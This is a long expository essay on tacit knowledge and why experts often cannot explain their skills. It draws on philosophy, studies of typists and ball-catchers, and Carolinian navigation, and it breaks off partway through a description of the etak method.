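# Tacit Knowledge and the Limits of Asking Experts How They Do It

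## What tacit knowledge is and why experts may be unable to state it

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone shows in what they do but does not, or cannot, put into words, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Explicit knowledge can be stated in words, numbers or diagrams, as in a bus timetable. The difference matters to anyone who needs somebody else's knowledge, such as a teacher or an engineer who wants to automate a job. Elicitation is getting a person or a system to make its knowledge available to others, by questions or other means. The obvious method is to ask for an account, which is whatever the performer says about how it does the task, but accounts often lack detail and some are wrong.

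The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi popularized the idea that we know more than we can tell. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he started from the example of riding a bicycle. People who can ride usually cannot say how they keep their balance. They may have no idea, or "an entirely wrong or grossly imperfect idea of it", and still ride. Since they coordinate their muscles every time, it would be odd to deny that they know how to do it, even though they cannot say what the small acts involved are.

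The same is true of perception, as when we recognise a face. Almost any description we give of an acquaintance also fits millions of other people, yet we could pick the acquaintance out from all of them at a glance. The British police of Polanyi's day had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, but even then used the picture only as one clue among others. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and he recognised the man only after seeing a film of him walking.

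Polanyi explained both cases by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. We attend *to* a whole (the ride, the face) by relying *on* its particulars (the muscle movements, the set of the eyes). He called our awareness of the whole focal and our awareness of the particulars subsidiary. A blindfolded person using a stick for the first time feels it jerk against the palm. With practice, the person stops noticing the jerks and feels objects at the far end of the stick. The person still relies on the sensations in the hand, but is aware of them only through what they reveal. Polanyi thought that nobody can attend to a particular and rely on it at the same time. For example, a batsman who looks at the bat spoils the stroke, and a speaker who repeats the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound finds that it loses its meaning.

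If that is right, asking performers about the particulars means asking them to stop using the particulars and start looking at them, which changes what the question is about. Polanyi still granted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and that this can help in training. But he thought that a learner who has mastered the fragments must still find the knack of putting them together.

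He also allowed for degrees of awareness. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling the whole body but cannot say what principle keeps it upright. At the other extreme, subjects in experiments by Ralph Hefferline and collaborators learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel, so they could not have described it in an interview. The experimenters could detect the twitch only by amplifying the muscle's electrical signal a million times.

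"Cannot tell" therefore covers two different claims, which Malik (2021) distinguishes in *Tacit Knowing*, drawing on the educational researcher Georg Hans Neuweg. In the weak sense, the performer cannot state the knowledge but an observer could. A physicist, for example, can write down the rules that a cyclist unknowingly follows. In the strong sense, nobody could ever state the knowledge. Malik counts Polanyi as a believer in the strong sense. Most practical elicitation requires only that the weak sense be common, and Polanyi's own examples support the weak sense far better than the strong one.

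### Knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) attacked the view that intelligent action always consists in applying truths one has first considered. He called its defenders intellectualists. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim that comes to mind. The opponent memorizes them all and can recite them on demand but still plays stupidly, because knowing *that* something is true is not enough for knowing *how* to play.

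Behind the example stands a regress argument, which runs as follows:

1. Suppose that to act intelligently a person must first consider some proposition, such as a maxim, and then act on it.
2. Considering a proposition is itself something people do, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly. The chess player may think of the wrong maxim, or of the right one too late.
3. For the move to be intelligent, then, the considering has to be intelligent as well.
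4. By the supposition in step 1, intelligent considering needs a further proposition, considered beforehand, about what to consider.
5. That further act needs another before it, and so on without end, so no intelligent act could ever begin.

Ryle compared the situation to a world in which nobody has any money, so nobody could get started by taking out a loan. He concluded that the supposition is false, and that intelligence lies in the manner of the performance itself. He also rejected the reply that the skilled player knows the maxims "implicitly", because someone could have all that implicit knowledge and still use it foolishly.

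The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out the main replies to the regress argument. Carl Ginet observed that a person leaving a room acts on the knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, without stating that fact to themselves. If facts can guide action in this way, step 1 misdescribes how people use facts, and an intellectualist can drop it. Defenders of Ryle have tried to rebuild the argument without step 1 because, they say, using the right fact at the right moment seems to take know-how. Jason Stanley has replied that such a regress would also apply to Ryle's own view, because applying know-how would then take more know-how. The safest conclusion is that skilled people do not have to recite rules to themselves before they act. Some scholars think Ryle never meant to prove more than that.

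In 2001 Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact, namely that a certain way of doing it is a way for you to do it. They based this partly on grammar. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" means that Mary knows the answer to a question, and "Mary knows how to swim" has the same form. One objection is that a pupil can know the relevant fact and still be unable to swim. Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truly says, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil believes it and now knows the fact, but still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson answered that the pupil knows the fact only as something observed, while knowing how to swim requires knowing the same fact in a practical form. Critics find this practical form obscure and suspect that it brings back know-how as something separate from knowing facts. Carlotta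 Pavese has tried to defend it by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations that the machine can already carry out.

The later version of the theory bears more directly on what experts can say. In *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson (2017) treat a skill as a disposition to come to know, at the moment of acting, the facts that should guide the action. One of their examples is the cricket batsman, who must choose a stroke against a ball that may travel at 160 kilometres an hour. Advanced players pick up information from the bowler's arm before the ball leaves the hand. The batsman then knows something like "it will come *there*", which no general formula, spoken before or after, captures. "Not all propositional knowledge is discursive knowledge," they write. On their view, a person can know a fact and be unable to explain it without pointing.

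That is why an expert's failure to verbalise does not settle the dispute. It looks as though it should: people can state the facts they know, experts often cannot state their know-how, so know-how is not knowledge of facts. But an intellectualist can reject the first premise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the argument seems to run together knowing how to do a thing and knowing how to explain it. Stanley's example is a punch-drunk boxer who can only act out his moves and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." He has expressed a fact he knows, though a listener who cannot see him learns nothing. (The example has a weakness. Any one demonstration may show only part of the boxer's way of fighting.)

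Ryle would not have expected the boxer to be eloquent either. He thought giving advice was a separate accomplishment that requires the abilities to abstract, to express and to impress, and that a person may perform superbly without them. Both sides therefore predict inarticulate experts. But Ryle held that it is always possible in principle to say why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he named Izaak Walton on fishing, Mrs Beeton on cooking and Aristotle on reasoning as people who had extracted the principles of a practice. He thought such principles help learners but are no part of what goes on in a master's head.

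Evidence from brain damage has not settled the matter. After an operation for epilepsy, a patient known as HM could form no new memories of facts or events, but over ten trials he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. Many psychologists and philosophers took this as proof that skill and factual knowledge occupy separate systems in the brain. Intellectualists point out that HM needed to be told the task again before each session, so factual knowledge played some part. HM's improvement matters more for elicitation than this dispute does, because his skill grew even though he could not remember practising it.

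### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

None of this helps an interviewer guess what is stopping a particular expert from explaining what they know. The sociologist Harry Collins has done more on that question than the philosophers. Kiesling (2010), in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, quotes his complaint that Polanyi "made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it is". To remedy this, Collins's 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* sorts such knowledge by the obstacle to making it explicit. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, he insists on dividing it into three kinds: relational, somatic and collective.

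Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but have not, because of how they relate to one another. They may be keeping a secret, lack the time to explain, or not realise that the other person lacks the knowledge. Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, a summary of Collins's book, describes his study of scientists who tried to build a new type of gas laser in the 1970s. The published papers even gave machining instructions for the electrodes and manufacturers' part numbers, but only scientists who had spent time with someone who already had a working laser succeeded.

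*‘Tacit knowledge’*, Gourlay's review of how researchers use the term, describes a stranger case that Collins later found among physicists who measured the quality of sapphire crystals. A Russian group reported a measurement that Western laboratories could not repeat, and the Westerners discounted the result until the Russians came to Britain and demonstrated it. Working side by side, the two teams then discovered that the Russians did not fully understand their own apparatus. The measurement depended a good deal on the thread that held up the crystal, and on how someone had polished or greased it. The Russians had not withheld these details, and could have explained them in one sentence if they had known that they mattered.

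Somatic tacit knowledge concerns the body, as in riding a bicycle. A description of the skill may exist but be of no use to someone who wants to ride. Collins disagrees with Polanyi about whether anyone can make such knowledge explicit. According to Université de Lorraine's *Appel à contributions/ Call for Papers* on his book, he thinks people sometimes can, where making it explicit means reproducing the skill with a machine. So a good observer may be able to state somatic knowledge even when the performer cannot, which is the weak sense of "cannot tell".

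Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people pick it up by living there. Balancing a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding it through traffic also takes a grasp of local conventions, such as how to make eye contact with a driver at a junction to get safe passage without provoking an unwanted response. Those conventions differ between Amsterdam and Delhi. In Commoncog's summary, Collins holds that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit at all, which is his most disputable claim. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) objects that his evidence for collective facts concerns only social dealings between individuals. If the objection holds, each rider individually has the relevant knowledge, having learned it from other riders, and an observer might be able to make more of it explicit than Collins supposes.

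Real skills combine different kinds of tacit knowledge. Driving a car involves all three, so an instructor can explain some of it to a learner, has to let the learner practise some of it, and may not notice the rest until driving in another country.

### Whether experts think while they act

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave a more radical reason to distrust what experts say. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described how people acquire a skill. Beginners follow rules that require no judgement, such as changing gear at a certain speed. With experience they see more and more situations as wholes, until as experts they see what to do and do it. By then they have stopped using the rules, even unconsciously. The brothers had a chess master, Julio Kaplan, play games at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read out to him at about one a second. He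 more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. On this view, an expert pressed for rules will fall back on the beginner's, and the questioner will write down a procedure that the expert gave up years ago.

Stanley and Williamson take Dreyfus's main objection to intellectualism to be about novelty. A surgeon can adjust the scalpel to a surprising complication, but a novice who has read all the same journals cannot, and stored rules do not seem to explain the difference. Stanley and Williamson answer that the surgeon's skill produces new knowledge about this patient at this moment, which stored rules did not have to contain in advance. The answer is fair, but with it they concede much of what matters to an interviewer, which is that the useful knowledge may not exist until the situation arises.

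Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, argues in *Thought in Action* (2016) that experts performing at their best often plan, deliberate and monitor what they are doing, and that this thinking does not usually spoil the performance. Practised people who want to improve need to keep noticing what they do. Other philosophers, including Christensen, Sutton and Bicknell, have also defended a role for factual knowledge in skilled action. If they are right, experts have something in mind while acting that they could report if asked at the right time.

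Kaplan's games are weak evidence for a general claim, since they involved one player and a very fast form of chess. At slower speeds, chess players plainly calculate. Dreyfus seems most convincing about quick and familiar actions, and Montero about performances that leave time or reason to reflect. But conscious thought during an action does not guarantee a true account of it. Ball players who make a catch are certainly thinking about the ball. They believe they watch it all the way, but they actually flick their gaze ahead to where it is about to be, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

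### Four reasons why asking fails

Asking an expert can fail for four reasons, and each calls for a different response. The knowledge may never have been in verbal form, the expert may give a false account, the listener may misunderstand a true one, or the expert may withhold what they know.

Performers cannot report knowledge they never held in verbal form, however willing they are. Hefferline's twitch is the clearest example. More often, the performer responds to a cue in the situation that they may or may not be able to name. Other knowledge seems never to have been verbal but was learned explicitly. Gourlay cites research on doctors who learned their biomedical science explicitly, stopped consulting it in everyday diagnosis, and could bring it back when a quick judgement did not work out. Skilled typists also learned the keyboard deliberately, but many can no longer place its letters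 correctly from memory.

False accounts are more dangerous than silence because people can mistake them for correct answers. Polanyi describes an experiment in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon came to expect the shock when they saw those syllables, but when asked which syllables they were, they sincerely named the wrong ones. A sincere but false account, built from what seems plausible, is called a confabulation, and the person who gives it doesn't feel that they are making anything up. The ball players' belief about their gaze is also a confabulation.

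A listener can also misunderstand a true account. Polanyi noted that every instruction leaves a gap the pupil must bridge by an intelligent effort, and that a pupil who does so discovers something the teacher did not say. A listener may bridge the gap wrongly and never find out. This can happen when the two parties attend to different parts of the same apparatus, which Collins called "mismatched salience" in the sapphire study. They may also think in different frameworks, as when Micronesian navigators told Western researchers of a canoe that stands still while islands move past it.

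Finally, experts may have a motive to withhold what they know. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, thinks that secrets and other relational knowledge deserve more attention than Collins gives them, in part because workers and professions have used the line between the tacit and the explicit to protect their position. An employee who explains a job completely may be easier to replace. Firms have similar worries. According to Commoncog, Taiichi Ohno resisted writing down Toyota's production system for many years because he feared losing the company's advantage over its competitors. But much of the knowledge was tacit for reasons other than secrecy, so when he did publish, few competitors managed to copy the system, and those that hired away Toyota's experts did no better.

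The four can look alike to an interviewer. Gourlay repeats a story about a lime kiln operator who walked out of an interview, saying the kiln "doesn't sound right". When pressed later to explain what he had heard, he said it was nothing an engineer would believe, and that he just knew. The researchers who reported this wrote that he "could not—or would not" say more. They had no way to tell which, and nobody recorded whether anything was wrong with the kiln.

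### Language models

The same difficulties arise with language models. A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. To write an answer, it selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The program is a neural network, a very long series of simple calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights during training. It runs the network on enormous amounts of text, compares its predictions with the words that follow, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on tasks, with a procedure that strengthens whatever tends to earn good scores from human raters or automatic checks.

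Language models undermine Collins's idea that people make a skill explicit when they reproduce it with a machine. An engineer who programs a robot to ride a bicycle from the equations of motion can say what the program does, but the developers of a language model can reproduce a skill without being able to say how the model performs it. The models have also learned, largely from text, to handle many social conventions that Collins thinks only a member of society could acquire.

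A user can ask a model why or how it gave an answer. The model generates this self-explanation in the same way as any other text, one piece after another. An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the behaviour. Ordinary training favours probable text and answers that score well, but it includes no check for faithfulness, so a self-explanation can be probable and score well without being faithful.

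While a language model processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. These change with every word of the input, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one question to the next. Anyone who can run the model on their own computers can record all its activations, which gives researchers a resource they lack with a cyclist. Someone must still work out what the numbers represent.

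## How to tell whether a skill can be reported, as shown by typists

People who plan to question an expert would want to know beforehand whether the answers will be useful. This is hard to study for most skills because nobody has a correct description to compare with the expert's. Typing is an exception because psychologists can ask typists where the letters are and check the answers against a keyboard.

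### What typists can say about the keyboard

*What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard* (Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues, 2013) reports four experiments. In the first, 100 university students and local residents took a short typing test and then had 80 seconds to write the letters onto a picture of a blank keyboard. They typed 72 words a minute on average, or about six keystrokes a second, with 94% accuracy. But on average they put only 15 letters in the right place, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to 'let your fingers do the walking'*.

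On average, the participants placed about fifteen letters correctly, or 57% of the alphabet. They put another 22% in the wrong place and left out the rest, according to The Dish's *Keyboard Consciousness* (2013). So the average typist wrote down about 21 letters, more than a quarter of them in the wrong place. An interviewer who had never seen a keyboard could not have told which letters were misplaced.

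Filling in a blank keyboard is hard because people must produce every answer unaided, and 80 seconds allows only about three seconds a letter. In the second experiment, the researchers asked about one key at a time, and accuracy rose to 79%. The Dish gives lower figures for a test in which participants named the letter of a key that lit up on a blank keyboard: about 55% right on the first try, and just over 65% for participants who could mime typing. The two sets of figures may count different things, but both are well below 94%. The third experiment tested recognition by having people judge answers they were shown. Snyder and colleagues found that the typists' knowledge was still incomplete and inaccurate.

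The comparison with typing may be unfair, because the participants could see the letters on the keys while they typed. Stockner, Mazzoni and Ianì (2024), in *Exploring the Discrepancy between Explicit and Implicit Keyboard Memory*, removed this problem by hiding the letters. They asked 20 young adults in Italy to locate the 21 letters of the Italian alphabet on a blank keyboard and then type two short texts. The participants located 46% of the letters correctly but typed with 83% accuracy. The researchers also checked that the texts did not favour letters that are easy to locate. The sample was small, and the participants typed only 25 words a minute, perhaps partly because they could not see the letters. Still, a gap of 37 percentage points is too large to attribute to glances at the keys.

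Typists can report part of the keyboard layout. Placing the 26 letters on the keys at random would get one right on average, and the Vanderbilt typists got 15. The Italian participants' success varied by letter, from 95% for A down to 20% for U. Of their 225 wrong answers, 90 named a key close to the right one in the same row and 21 named an adjacent key in another row. Nearly half the wrong answers were therefore near misses, far more than blind guessing would produce. Stockner and colleagues stress the other 114, which were far off, as a sign of how little the participants knew. Still, a questioner could get a rough sketch of the keyboard from these people, and a better one by pooling several of their answers.

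### Letting the performer do the task first

How much typists can report also depends on what they have just been doing. In 2010 Liu, Crump and Logan asked skilled typists to judge the direction from one letter's key to another's. One group had to imagine the keyboard, another could look at it, and a third typed the two letters before answering. The group that imagined the keyboard made larger errors and took longer to answer than either of the others. The same happened in a second experiment, in which the typists had to place one key relative to another.

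Looking at a keyboard helps, as expected. Typing the letters also helps, which is more surprising because these people had already typed them many thousands of times. They were probably using the movement they had just made as evidence. A typist who has just typed R and then N can notice which way the hand moved instead of recalling where the keys are.

Ianì, Stockner and Mazzoni (2024), in *Explicit and implicit memory for the QWERTY keyboard*, found that people reported key positions aloud less accurately while tapping with their hands and arms than while moving their legs and feet. The researchers think that people partly simulate the typing movement to answer, and that tapping interferes with that simulation. Pointing at the key was no better than naming its position. This makes sense if pointing only expresses an answer that the person has already reached, while typing helps to produce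 one.

Interviewers should therefore have performers do the task, or at least go through its real movements, just before they answer. A mechanic should have the engine within reach, and someone asked about a knot should have a piece of rope. (Asking people to talk *during* the task, known as think-aloud, is a separate method with its own rules.) But people who answer just after performing are partly observing themselves, and a camera might have recorded the same facts. Typists can see which key a finger moved to, but this does not tell them how they found the key.

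### The two-loop theory

Why would a typist need to watch the fingers at all? Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump proposed that skilled typing involves two nested processes, which they called the outer loop and the inner loop. Yamaguchi and Logan (2014), in *Pushing Typists Back on the Learning Curve*, describe how the two work together. Suppose that a typist is copying a sentence about a dog:

1. The outer loop handles language. It takes in the sentence, divides it into words and passes them on one at a time.
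2. The inner loop receives the word "dog" and activates the keystrokes for D, O and G together.
3. The inner loop then carries out the keystrokes in the right order. They overlap in time, so one finger can already be on its way to O while another is pressing D.
4. To keep the movements on course, the inner loop uses touch: the edges of the keys, their resistance and the positions of the fingers.
5. The outer loop uses the screen. If "dog" appears there, it goes on to the next word.

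The outer loop sends down a word but does not receive the details of how the fingers typed it. It also handles language, so when somebody asks where the G is, the question goes to the outer loop, while the information that guides the finger is in the inner loop. Beginners, by contrast, must attend to every step as they read a letter, search for its key, move a finger there and press it.

If the theory is right, it should be possible to mislead one loop without misleading the other. Logan and Crump tried this in 2010 with a program that sometimes corrected typists' mistakes on the screen and sometimes inserted mistakes into words they had typed correctly. When asked about their errors, the typists tended to take credit for the corrected words and accept blame for the inserted mistakes. Their typing speed, however, depended on the keys they had actually hit. Typists normally slow down just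 after hitting a wrong key, and these typists did so after their real mistakes, even those the program had corrected, but not after the inserted ones.

The typists' reports were therefore mild confabulations, based on what the screen showed. The rhythm of their keystrokes was a more accurate record of their errors than anything they said.

In a 2009 experiment, Logan and Crump tested what happens when typists do attend to their hands. Before each word, a cue told the typist to type either the whole word or only the letters that belong to one hand. For "dog" and the left hand, that would mean typing D and G but not O. Typists slowed down markedly and made more errors, even on words where they had no letters to leave out. The disruption did not occur when colours marked which letters to type, so that typists didn't have to think about hands. Their difficulty was therefore in finding out which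 hand was about to type a letter, rather than in selecting letters. Logan and Crump's explanation is that the outer loop had to slow the inner loop down to monitor it.

Making experts work slowly may not be enough to make them aware of each step, as beginners are. In a related test, Yamaguchi and Logan had skilled typists use a keyboard that a laser projects onto a flat surface. Without the feel of the keys, people type much more slowly and have to monitor individual keystrokes. Yet the typists still seemed to plan and remember familiar words as single units. These units broke up only when the letters were scrambled so that they no longer formed words. Unfamiliar material therefore seems a better way to bring out the individual steps, though an expert may then be using a different method from the usual one.

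The separation between the loops is probably not complete. Snyder and colleagues found no relation between how accurately people typed and how many keys they could locate, as one would expect if the two kinds of knowledge were independent. Stockner and colleagues, who hid the letters, found that more accurate typists also located more keys (a correlation of 0.55, though with only 20 people). They suspect that being able to see the keys had masked the relation in the earlier experiment. In *Typing expertise in a large student population*, Pinet, Zielinski and colleagues (2022) suggest that the separation may also depend on how practised the typist is, and they doubt that the established models of typing fit today's young typists. The two-loop theory still explains well why a fluent typist can report the words but not the keystrokes.

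### Maps and routes

The theory places knowledge of the keys in the inner loop but leaves open what form the knowledge takes. It could be a mental map, like a picture of the keyboard, or a collection of routes from key to key. A commuter can know the way from home to the station and from the station to the office without being able to point from the office towards home. Routes would more easily explain why typists in the 2010 study judged direction poorly.

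Researchers at Brooklyn College tested how such knowledge might be organized by having 38 people type five-letter strings with a cardboard box over their hands and the keyboard. Nothing they typed appeared on the screen. Some strings were English words, some were invented strings with the letter pairs common in English, and some were random. People made more errors on the random strings than on either of the others, and no more errors on the invented strings than on real words. So the fingers did not need a whole familiar word to find the keys. They needed common pairs of letters, or perhaps just common letters, since random strings contain more Qs and Zs. (Real words did help with speed.)

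The results of typing one letter at a time also show that sequence matters. Stockner and colleagues compared their participants with 20 people of similar age and the same mix of sexes from the earlier study by Ianì and colleagues, who had typed single letters on a keyboard with no visible labels. The single-letter group got only 55% right, compared with 83% for those who typed whole texts. The two groups were about equally good at saying where the keys were, so the difference was in the typing task. The comparison is exploratory, because the researchers made it after the fact and between separate groups of people.

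If this holds up, much of the gap between what typists do and what they say comes from the question they are asked. Answering "Where is the U?" requires recalling one key in isolation, and typists aren't very good at that with their fingers either. They are good at typing U when it comes after Q or before N. The same seems to be true of music. In a case study that Stockner and colleagues cite, a pianist who had learned a passage could recall it better by playing it than by writing it down, because in writing each note gave less of a prompt for the next. An interviewer who wants to learn about one step of a procedure may therefore have to let the performer start from the beginning.

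### Whether typists forgot the keyboard or never learned it

Psychologists call an action automatic when people can perform it without conscious thought or intention, as when they tie their shoelaces. The usual theory is that an action becomes automatic after a stage in which people perform it consciously. *Mobile Typing as a Window into Sensorimotor and Cognitive Function* relates a classic model of this kind, by Paul Fitts and Michael Posner, to typing. Learners begin by searching for keys and deliberately memorizing the layout, and end by typing without needing to think about it. If this is right, typists once knew where every key was, and the knowledge faded because they no longer needed it.

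If explicit knowledge fades with practice, people who have just learned a keyboard should know its layout better than people who have used one for years. Snyder and colleagues tested this in their fourth experiment by having 24 skilled QWERTY typists learn to touch-type on a Dvorak keyboard, which puts the letters in different places. After about two hours of practice, the typists filled in blank keyboards of both kinds. They placed an average of 17 letters correctly on the Dvorak keyboard, about as many as on the QWERTY keyboard, which they had used for roughly 12 years.

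Logan concluded that people cannot report the positions of the keys "because we don't consciously learn how to do it in the first place". The result counts against the simplest version of the fading theory, which predicts that the new learners would have nearly complete explicit knowledge of the keyboard. But they learned 17 letters in two hours, so they must have acquired some explicit knowledge. A single measurement also can't show how that knowledge changes over time. The typists might once have known all 26 positions on the QWERTY keyboard and forgotten some since, while their knowledge of the Dvorak keyboard was still growing. Ruling this out would require testing the same learners repeatedly from their first day. The learners were also experienced typists, who may have relied on habits that a true beginner lacks.

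Why some typists can't recall the whole keyboard probably depends on how they learned to type. Logan recalled that when he was a boy, one of the first assignments in typing class "was to memorize the keyboard". Anyone taught that way who can't fill in a blank keyboard today must have forgotten some of it. But many people now pick up typing by using a computer. Pinet and colleagues found that students can become skilled through such incidental practice, and fewer than half of the Brooklyn typists had received any formal instruction. For people who learned without instruction, the better explanation is that their explicit knowledge of the keyboard was never complete.

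How experts learned a procedure affects where else a questioner can look for a description of it. If they learned it from a teacher or a manual, the questioner may be able to find the manual, though it may describe what beginners do. If they learned it by trial and error, a description may never have existed.

### Catching a ball

Typists who leave a key blank show that they don't know it, but ball players wrongly believe that they watch the ball all the way, so they give no sign that their account is unreliable. In 2010 Reed, McLeod and Dienes published a study of another false belief about catching.

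A fielder under a high ball has to decide whether to run forwards or backwards. It would be very difficult to calculate where the ball will land, but there is a simpler method, which uses only the angle at which the fielder is looking up. Suppose the ball travels horizontally at a constant speed *u* and stays in the air for a time *T*, and ignore air resistance and the fielder's height. At time *t*, the ball's height is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal distance from the landing point is *u*(*T* − *t*). For a fielder standing at the landing point, the tangent of the angle of gaze is the height divided by the distance:

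tan(angle) = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) / *u*(*T* − *t*) = *gt* / 2*u*

The factor (*T* − *t*) cancels, so the tangent grows at a steady rate. If its growth slows, the ball will land in front of the fielder, and if its growth speeds up, the ball will land behind. A fielder who runs to keep the growth steady will meet the ball without working out where it will land. The angle itself keeps rising until the catch.

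Catchers control the angle of their gaze in this way, but Reed, McLeod and Dienes found that most people could not describe how the angle would change when asked to imagine making a catch. Many could not pick out the right description even when they had just caught a ball. Some confidently chose a description of something that would have guaranteed a miss. A fielder whose gaze rose and then fell, for instance, would see the ball drop to the ground in front of them, but that description is tempting because the ball itself rises and then falls.

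Many of the catchers answered wrongly even though they had just done the task, like the typists in the experiment on directions. This is probably because catchers are looking at the ball and have no reason to notice the angle of their own head and eyes, whereas typists can notice where their hand has gone. The catchers' false answers seem to come from what they know about balls, much as a language model may add two numbers by one method and then describe the method taught in school.

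### Signs that a skill will resist questioning

Questioners can check for several warning signs before committing themselves to a long interview. No single sign is conclusive.

- The steps come too fast to consider one by one. At six keystrokes a second, a typist has about a sixth of a second for each. A questioner can time the performance from a video.
- The performer reaches for the tools when asked a question, or says "let me show you". This suggests that the answer depends on the movement, so the questioner should let them make it.
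- The performance gets worse when the performer attends to the part in question, as typing did when people had to think about their hands.
- The performer can't start in the middle, or does badly when a step comes up on its own.
- The performer learned by doing the task, and cannot remember anyone explaining it.
- The performer gets checkable details wrong. Before relying on answers that nobody can verify, a questioner should ask a few questions whose answers are already known, or can be read off a recording.

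Confidence is missing from the list because it is a poor guide, as the catchers' answers show.

The signs apply to parts of a skill, so one person may show them for some questions and not others. A secretary who cannot say where the B key is can still explain why a letter to a client needs a different opening from a letter to a colleague. When an expert goes silent or is obviously guessing, a questioner can often learn more by asking about larger units, such as what the expert was trying to achieve, and recording the movements with a camera.

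## How to tell whether the questioner has understood, as shown by Micronesian navigators

Psychologists could check the typists' answers against a keyboard, but anthropologists who interview a navigator have nothing similar to check an account against. When the account makes no sense to them, they may blame the navigator instead of their own understanding. This happened with navigators from the Caroline Islands, a chain of mostly low coral islands in Micronesia, in the western Pacific. These navigators learned to cross open sea without charts or instruments and to find islands visible from no more than about twelve miles away.

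In 1964 the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin published an essay comparing European navigators with those of Truk (now Chuuk), a group of islands in the Carolines. He wrote that the European navigator starts from general principles, plans a course before leaving, and can describe the whole procedure in words. He called the Trukese procedure nonverbal, and thought it involved no explicit principles and no plan beyond reaching a particular island. Two years later another anthropologist, Gerald Berreman, condensed the essay into a paragraph. He wrote that the Trukese navigator responds to the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the hull as he goes along. The navigator can point to his goal at any time, "but he cannot describe his course".

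Berreman's student Lucy Suchman (1985) put that paragraph on the first page of *Plans and Situated Actions*, her thesis on communication between people and machines. She used the two navigators to represent two theories of action. In the first, which she found in cognitive science, people act by carrying out plans. In the second, which she defended, people respond to circumstances as they arise, and a plan is only a vague statement made beforehand or a tidy account given afterwards. She thought that all action, planned or not, is essentially like the Trukese navigator's. Her main case was a photocopier's computerised help system, whose designers had assumed the first theory.

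Fifteen years before Suchman's thesis, Gladwin himself had published strong evidence that the navigator can describe his course. Suchman may well still be right about plans, and her argument does not depend on the navigator being unable to describe it.

### What navigators teach their pupils

In 1967 Gladwin spent two and a half months on Puluwat, a Caroline atoll west of Truk, studying how its navigators think. His book about them, *East Is a Big Bird* (1970), differs a good deal from his essay. Abraham Stahl's *Cognitive Processes in Navigation* (1977) cites what Gladwin wrote about their training. Teachers gave formal lessons on shore about the stars, the courses between islands, wave patterns and sailing against the wind. They taught mostly by speaking, using pebbles on the sand to represent stars and islands. Pupils had to memorize a huge number of facts, and teachers tested them until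 they could rattle off the stars for the voyage out and back between any island and all the others. A navigator knew the special marks for 55 sea routes and could recall any item separately when he needed it.

In *Navigation in the Western Carolines*, the anthropologist Ward Goodenough (2011) explains that pupils' learning is founded on a compass of 32 points around the horizon, which exists only in the navigator's mind. The points are named after the places where certain stars rise and set. The rising of Altair, for example, marks east. A pupil first learns the points in order, and then the point opposite each one. Then, for every pair of opposites, he learns the pair at right angles to it, so that when cloud hides the star ahead he can steer by one off to the side. In an exercise called Island Looking, he imagines himself on an island, goes round the compass naming the nearest place in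 each direction, and then does the same for every other island he knows.

A navigator with this training can describe his course. The course from Puluwat to Tol, an island in Truk 160 miles away, is "the rising of Altair". The star's name gives the direction just as well as the line on a chart or the number of degrees that Europeans might expect.

*The Organisation of Navigational Knowledge on Puluwat* (Riesenberg 1972) describes eleven of the systems that navigators use to remember what they know. Ten of them rely on an image. In Reef Hole Probing, the navigator imagines poking a stick into a hole in Puluwat's reef, where a parrot fish lives. The fish flees to a hole in another island's reef, and the navigator must say which star it swims under. He chases it from island to island until it returns home and he catches it. One of Riesenberg's two main informants later gave an American student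 70 or 80 groupings and sub-groupings of navigational information. Riesenberg, who had done this work between other tasks on a short visit, had heard only a small part of what the man could put into words.

David Lewis, a doctor who had twice sailed across the Atlantic alone, went to sea with Pacific navigators and covered 1,680 miles of open ocean without instruments under their instruction. He described their methods in *We, the Navigators* (1972). In a foreword to the book, Riesenberg wrote that outsiders had missed information they could have had because they "did not know enough to ask the right questions".

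Gladwin's essay gives a very different picture from his book. This seems to be because the essay describes what a navigator does at sea, while the book also covers what he learned on shore. A navigator has no reason to recite his lessons while sailing, so someone who watches him only at sea could easily conclude that he never had any. Navigators on Truk may instead have known less than those on Puluwat, but that seems less likely because Goodenough reports that the same basic system was in use throughout the western Carolines, with differences that hardly affected a voyage.

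### How etak works

A star course gives the navigator a direction, but he must also know how far he has come. Low islands are easy to sail past, and a canoe that has gone too far may never find land. Carolinian navigators keep track of their progress by a method called etak, a word that Goodenough translates as "dragging". It works as follows:

1. Before the voyage, the navigator chooses a reference island that lies well off to one side of the route. He will not see it on the way.
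2. He knows from his lessons which star point it lies under as seen from the starting island, and which as seen from the destination.
3. Once the canoe is out of sight of land, he imagines it standing still beneath the stars while the islands move. The destination comes closer, the starting island falls behind, and the reference island slides backwards along the horizon.
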